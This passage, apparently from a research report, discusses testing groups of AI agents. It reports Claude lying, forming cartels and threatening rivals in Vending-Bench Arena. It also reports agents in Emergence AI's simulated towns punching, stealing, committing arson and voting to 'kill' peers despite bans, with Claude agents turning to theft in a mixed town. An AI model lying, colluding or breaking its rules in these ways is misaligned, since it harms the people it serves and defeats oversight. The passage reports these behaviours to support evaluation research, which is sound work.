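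A change in training can also remove bad behaviour. Anderson describes how Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents compete to make money. Anthropic traced this to training on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents. When it left that training out of Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared.

In one Anthropic experiment, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts of its own, and all the facts together favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time, whichever model it ran. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running other models only 17% to 36%. Better models evidently help, but the single-agent scores were all too high to show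 which model would work well in a group.

### Worlds of one kind and a mixed world

Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, studied what happens when different models live together. Their company, Emergence AI, ran five copies of a simulated town for 15 days, with ten agents in each. In four towns all the agents ran the same model, and the fifth had a mixture of the four models. The rules banned theft, violence, arson and deception, but the agents had tools for punching, stealing and setting fire to buildings. They needed energy to survive and could also die if the others voted to remove them. The crime figures come from the company's own post, Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*:

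| Agents in the town | Punches, thefts and arson | Alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 |
| Mixture of all four | 352 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |

The Grok agents were all dead after about four days. They had committed at least 4.6 crimes per agent per day, about the same rate as in the Gemini town, so the totals overstate the difference between the two models.

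Claude agents committed no crimes when they lived only with each other, but some turned to theft and intimidation in the mixed town. Emergence AI suggests that they learned this from the others. They may also have been retaliating, or competing for energy that others were stealing. To separate these explanations, one could put Claude agents in a town where they see thefts but never lose anything themselves.

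Akkil and colleagues also noticed that crime in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off, and suggested that the agents might have developed some restraint. But according to the company's post, crime levelled off when seven of the ten agents died, which is a simpler explanation.

Every town had more than one agent, so the study only compares groups. It suggests that testing a model among copies of itself may not predict how it behaves in a group with different models. Emergence AI ran each town several times and found the same general pattern, but the published figures come from one run per town, and the company says it is not making causal claims about the models.

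Emergence AI also has a commercial interest in the conclusion because, according to Verdict, it builds agents and systems to coordinate them for businesses. Its chief executive, Satya Nitta, argues from the results that training models to behave is not enough and that agents need a separate safety layer based on mathematical proof. The study did not test such a layer, but it includes a simple example of why one might help. The software let agents vote only in the town hall, whatever they wanted or argued. This kind of limit is compositional, because if no agent can vote elsewhere, no group can. Removing the tools for punching, stealing and arson would have cut the recorded crimes to zero in every town, but agents could still have lied in ordinary messages.

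A second study, in September 2026, covered seven towns over 16 days. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, reports that the company staged shocks such as phishing attacks and misinformation campaigns. In one case, agents accepted false information without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. Barkley does not compare mixed towns with single-model towns, so the report adds little to the finding about Claude.

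### Testing the group itself

If tests of one agent aren't enough, developers have to test groups, including groups of different sizes. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a game together. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of code changes that made it into the finished program fell steeply as the group grew. Newer models got most of their changes in even with 80 agents, though some did so mainly by avoiding one another's files. Testing only ten agents would have made the older models look much better than they were in large groups.

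Mixing models produces too many combinations to test. Ten agents running four possible models can form 286 mixtures, even ignoring which agent has which role, and the May study tried five of them. Shen and colleagues handled a similar problem by drawing 90 organisations at random, with 3 to 16 agents, different chains of command and different shares of agents instructed to ignore ethics. Organisations with more agents without that instruction scored higher on ethics and lower on business, while the chain of command had much less effect.

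A tester can also plant a deviant agent to see whether the others correct, ignore or copy it. Ashery and colleagues did this with agents that always named the same letter, and Vaid did it with an agent that cheated. Otherwise, the tester has to wait for a deviant to appear by chance, as DeepMind's researchers did.

One run is rarely enough. If a failure occurs in 5% of runs, a tester needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. A run with 100 interacting agents still counts as one run, because each agent's actions affect the others.

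Another useful measurement is how much more an observer can learn from several agents together than from each separately. Suppose two robots each choose the left or right door at random and jam whenever they choose the same one. One robot's log doesn't help predict jams, because the robot jams on half its trips whichever door it takes. An observer with both logs can identify every jam. In information theory terms, each log alone provides 0 bits about whether a trip ends in a jam, and the two together provide 1 bit.

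This doesn't prove the robots influence each other, since they choose independently. To check for influence, the observer could pair one robot's log from Monday with the other's from Tuesday. If the robots choose different doors on 90% of trips in logs from the same day but only 50% in logs from different days, something connects their choices, which could be direct influence or a signal that both receive.

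The test also has to include the surroundings that the agents share. Help Net Security's *When AI agents interact, risk can emerge without warning* describes a study from the Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems that treats risk as a property of the whole system. The researchers designed a way to diagram such systems that shows the environment as well as the agents, so an engineer could include the snow outside the doorway or a shared library of proofs. They applied it to imagined cases, an electricity grid and a welfare office, so we don't yet know whether it can predict a real failure. The surroundings also don't determine everything, since Emergence AI's five towns had the same buildings, rules and tools, and their crime totals still ranged from 0 to 683.

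Few developers publish results of this kind when they release a model. Anderson looked at *system cards*, the documents in which developers report their tests of a new model. By his count in August 2026, the card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 included some basic tests of what groups of agents can do, and the only other multi-agent test in any card was Vending-Bench Arena. Anthropic published its experiments on sabotage and group decisions separately, as research.
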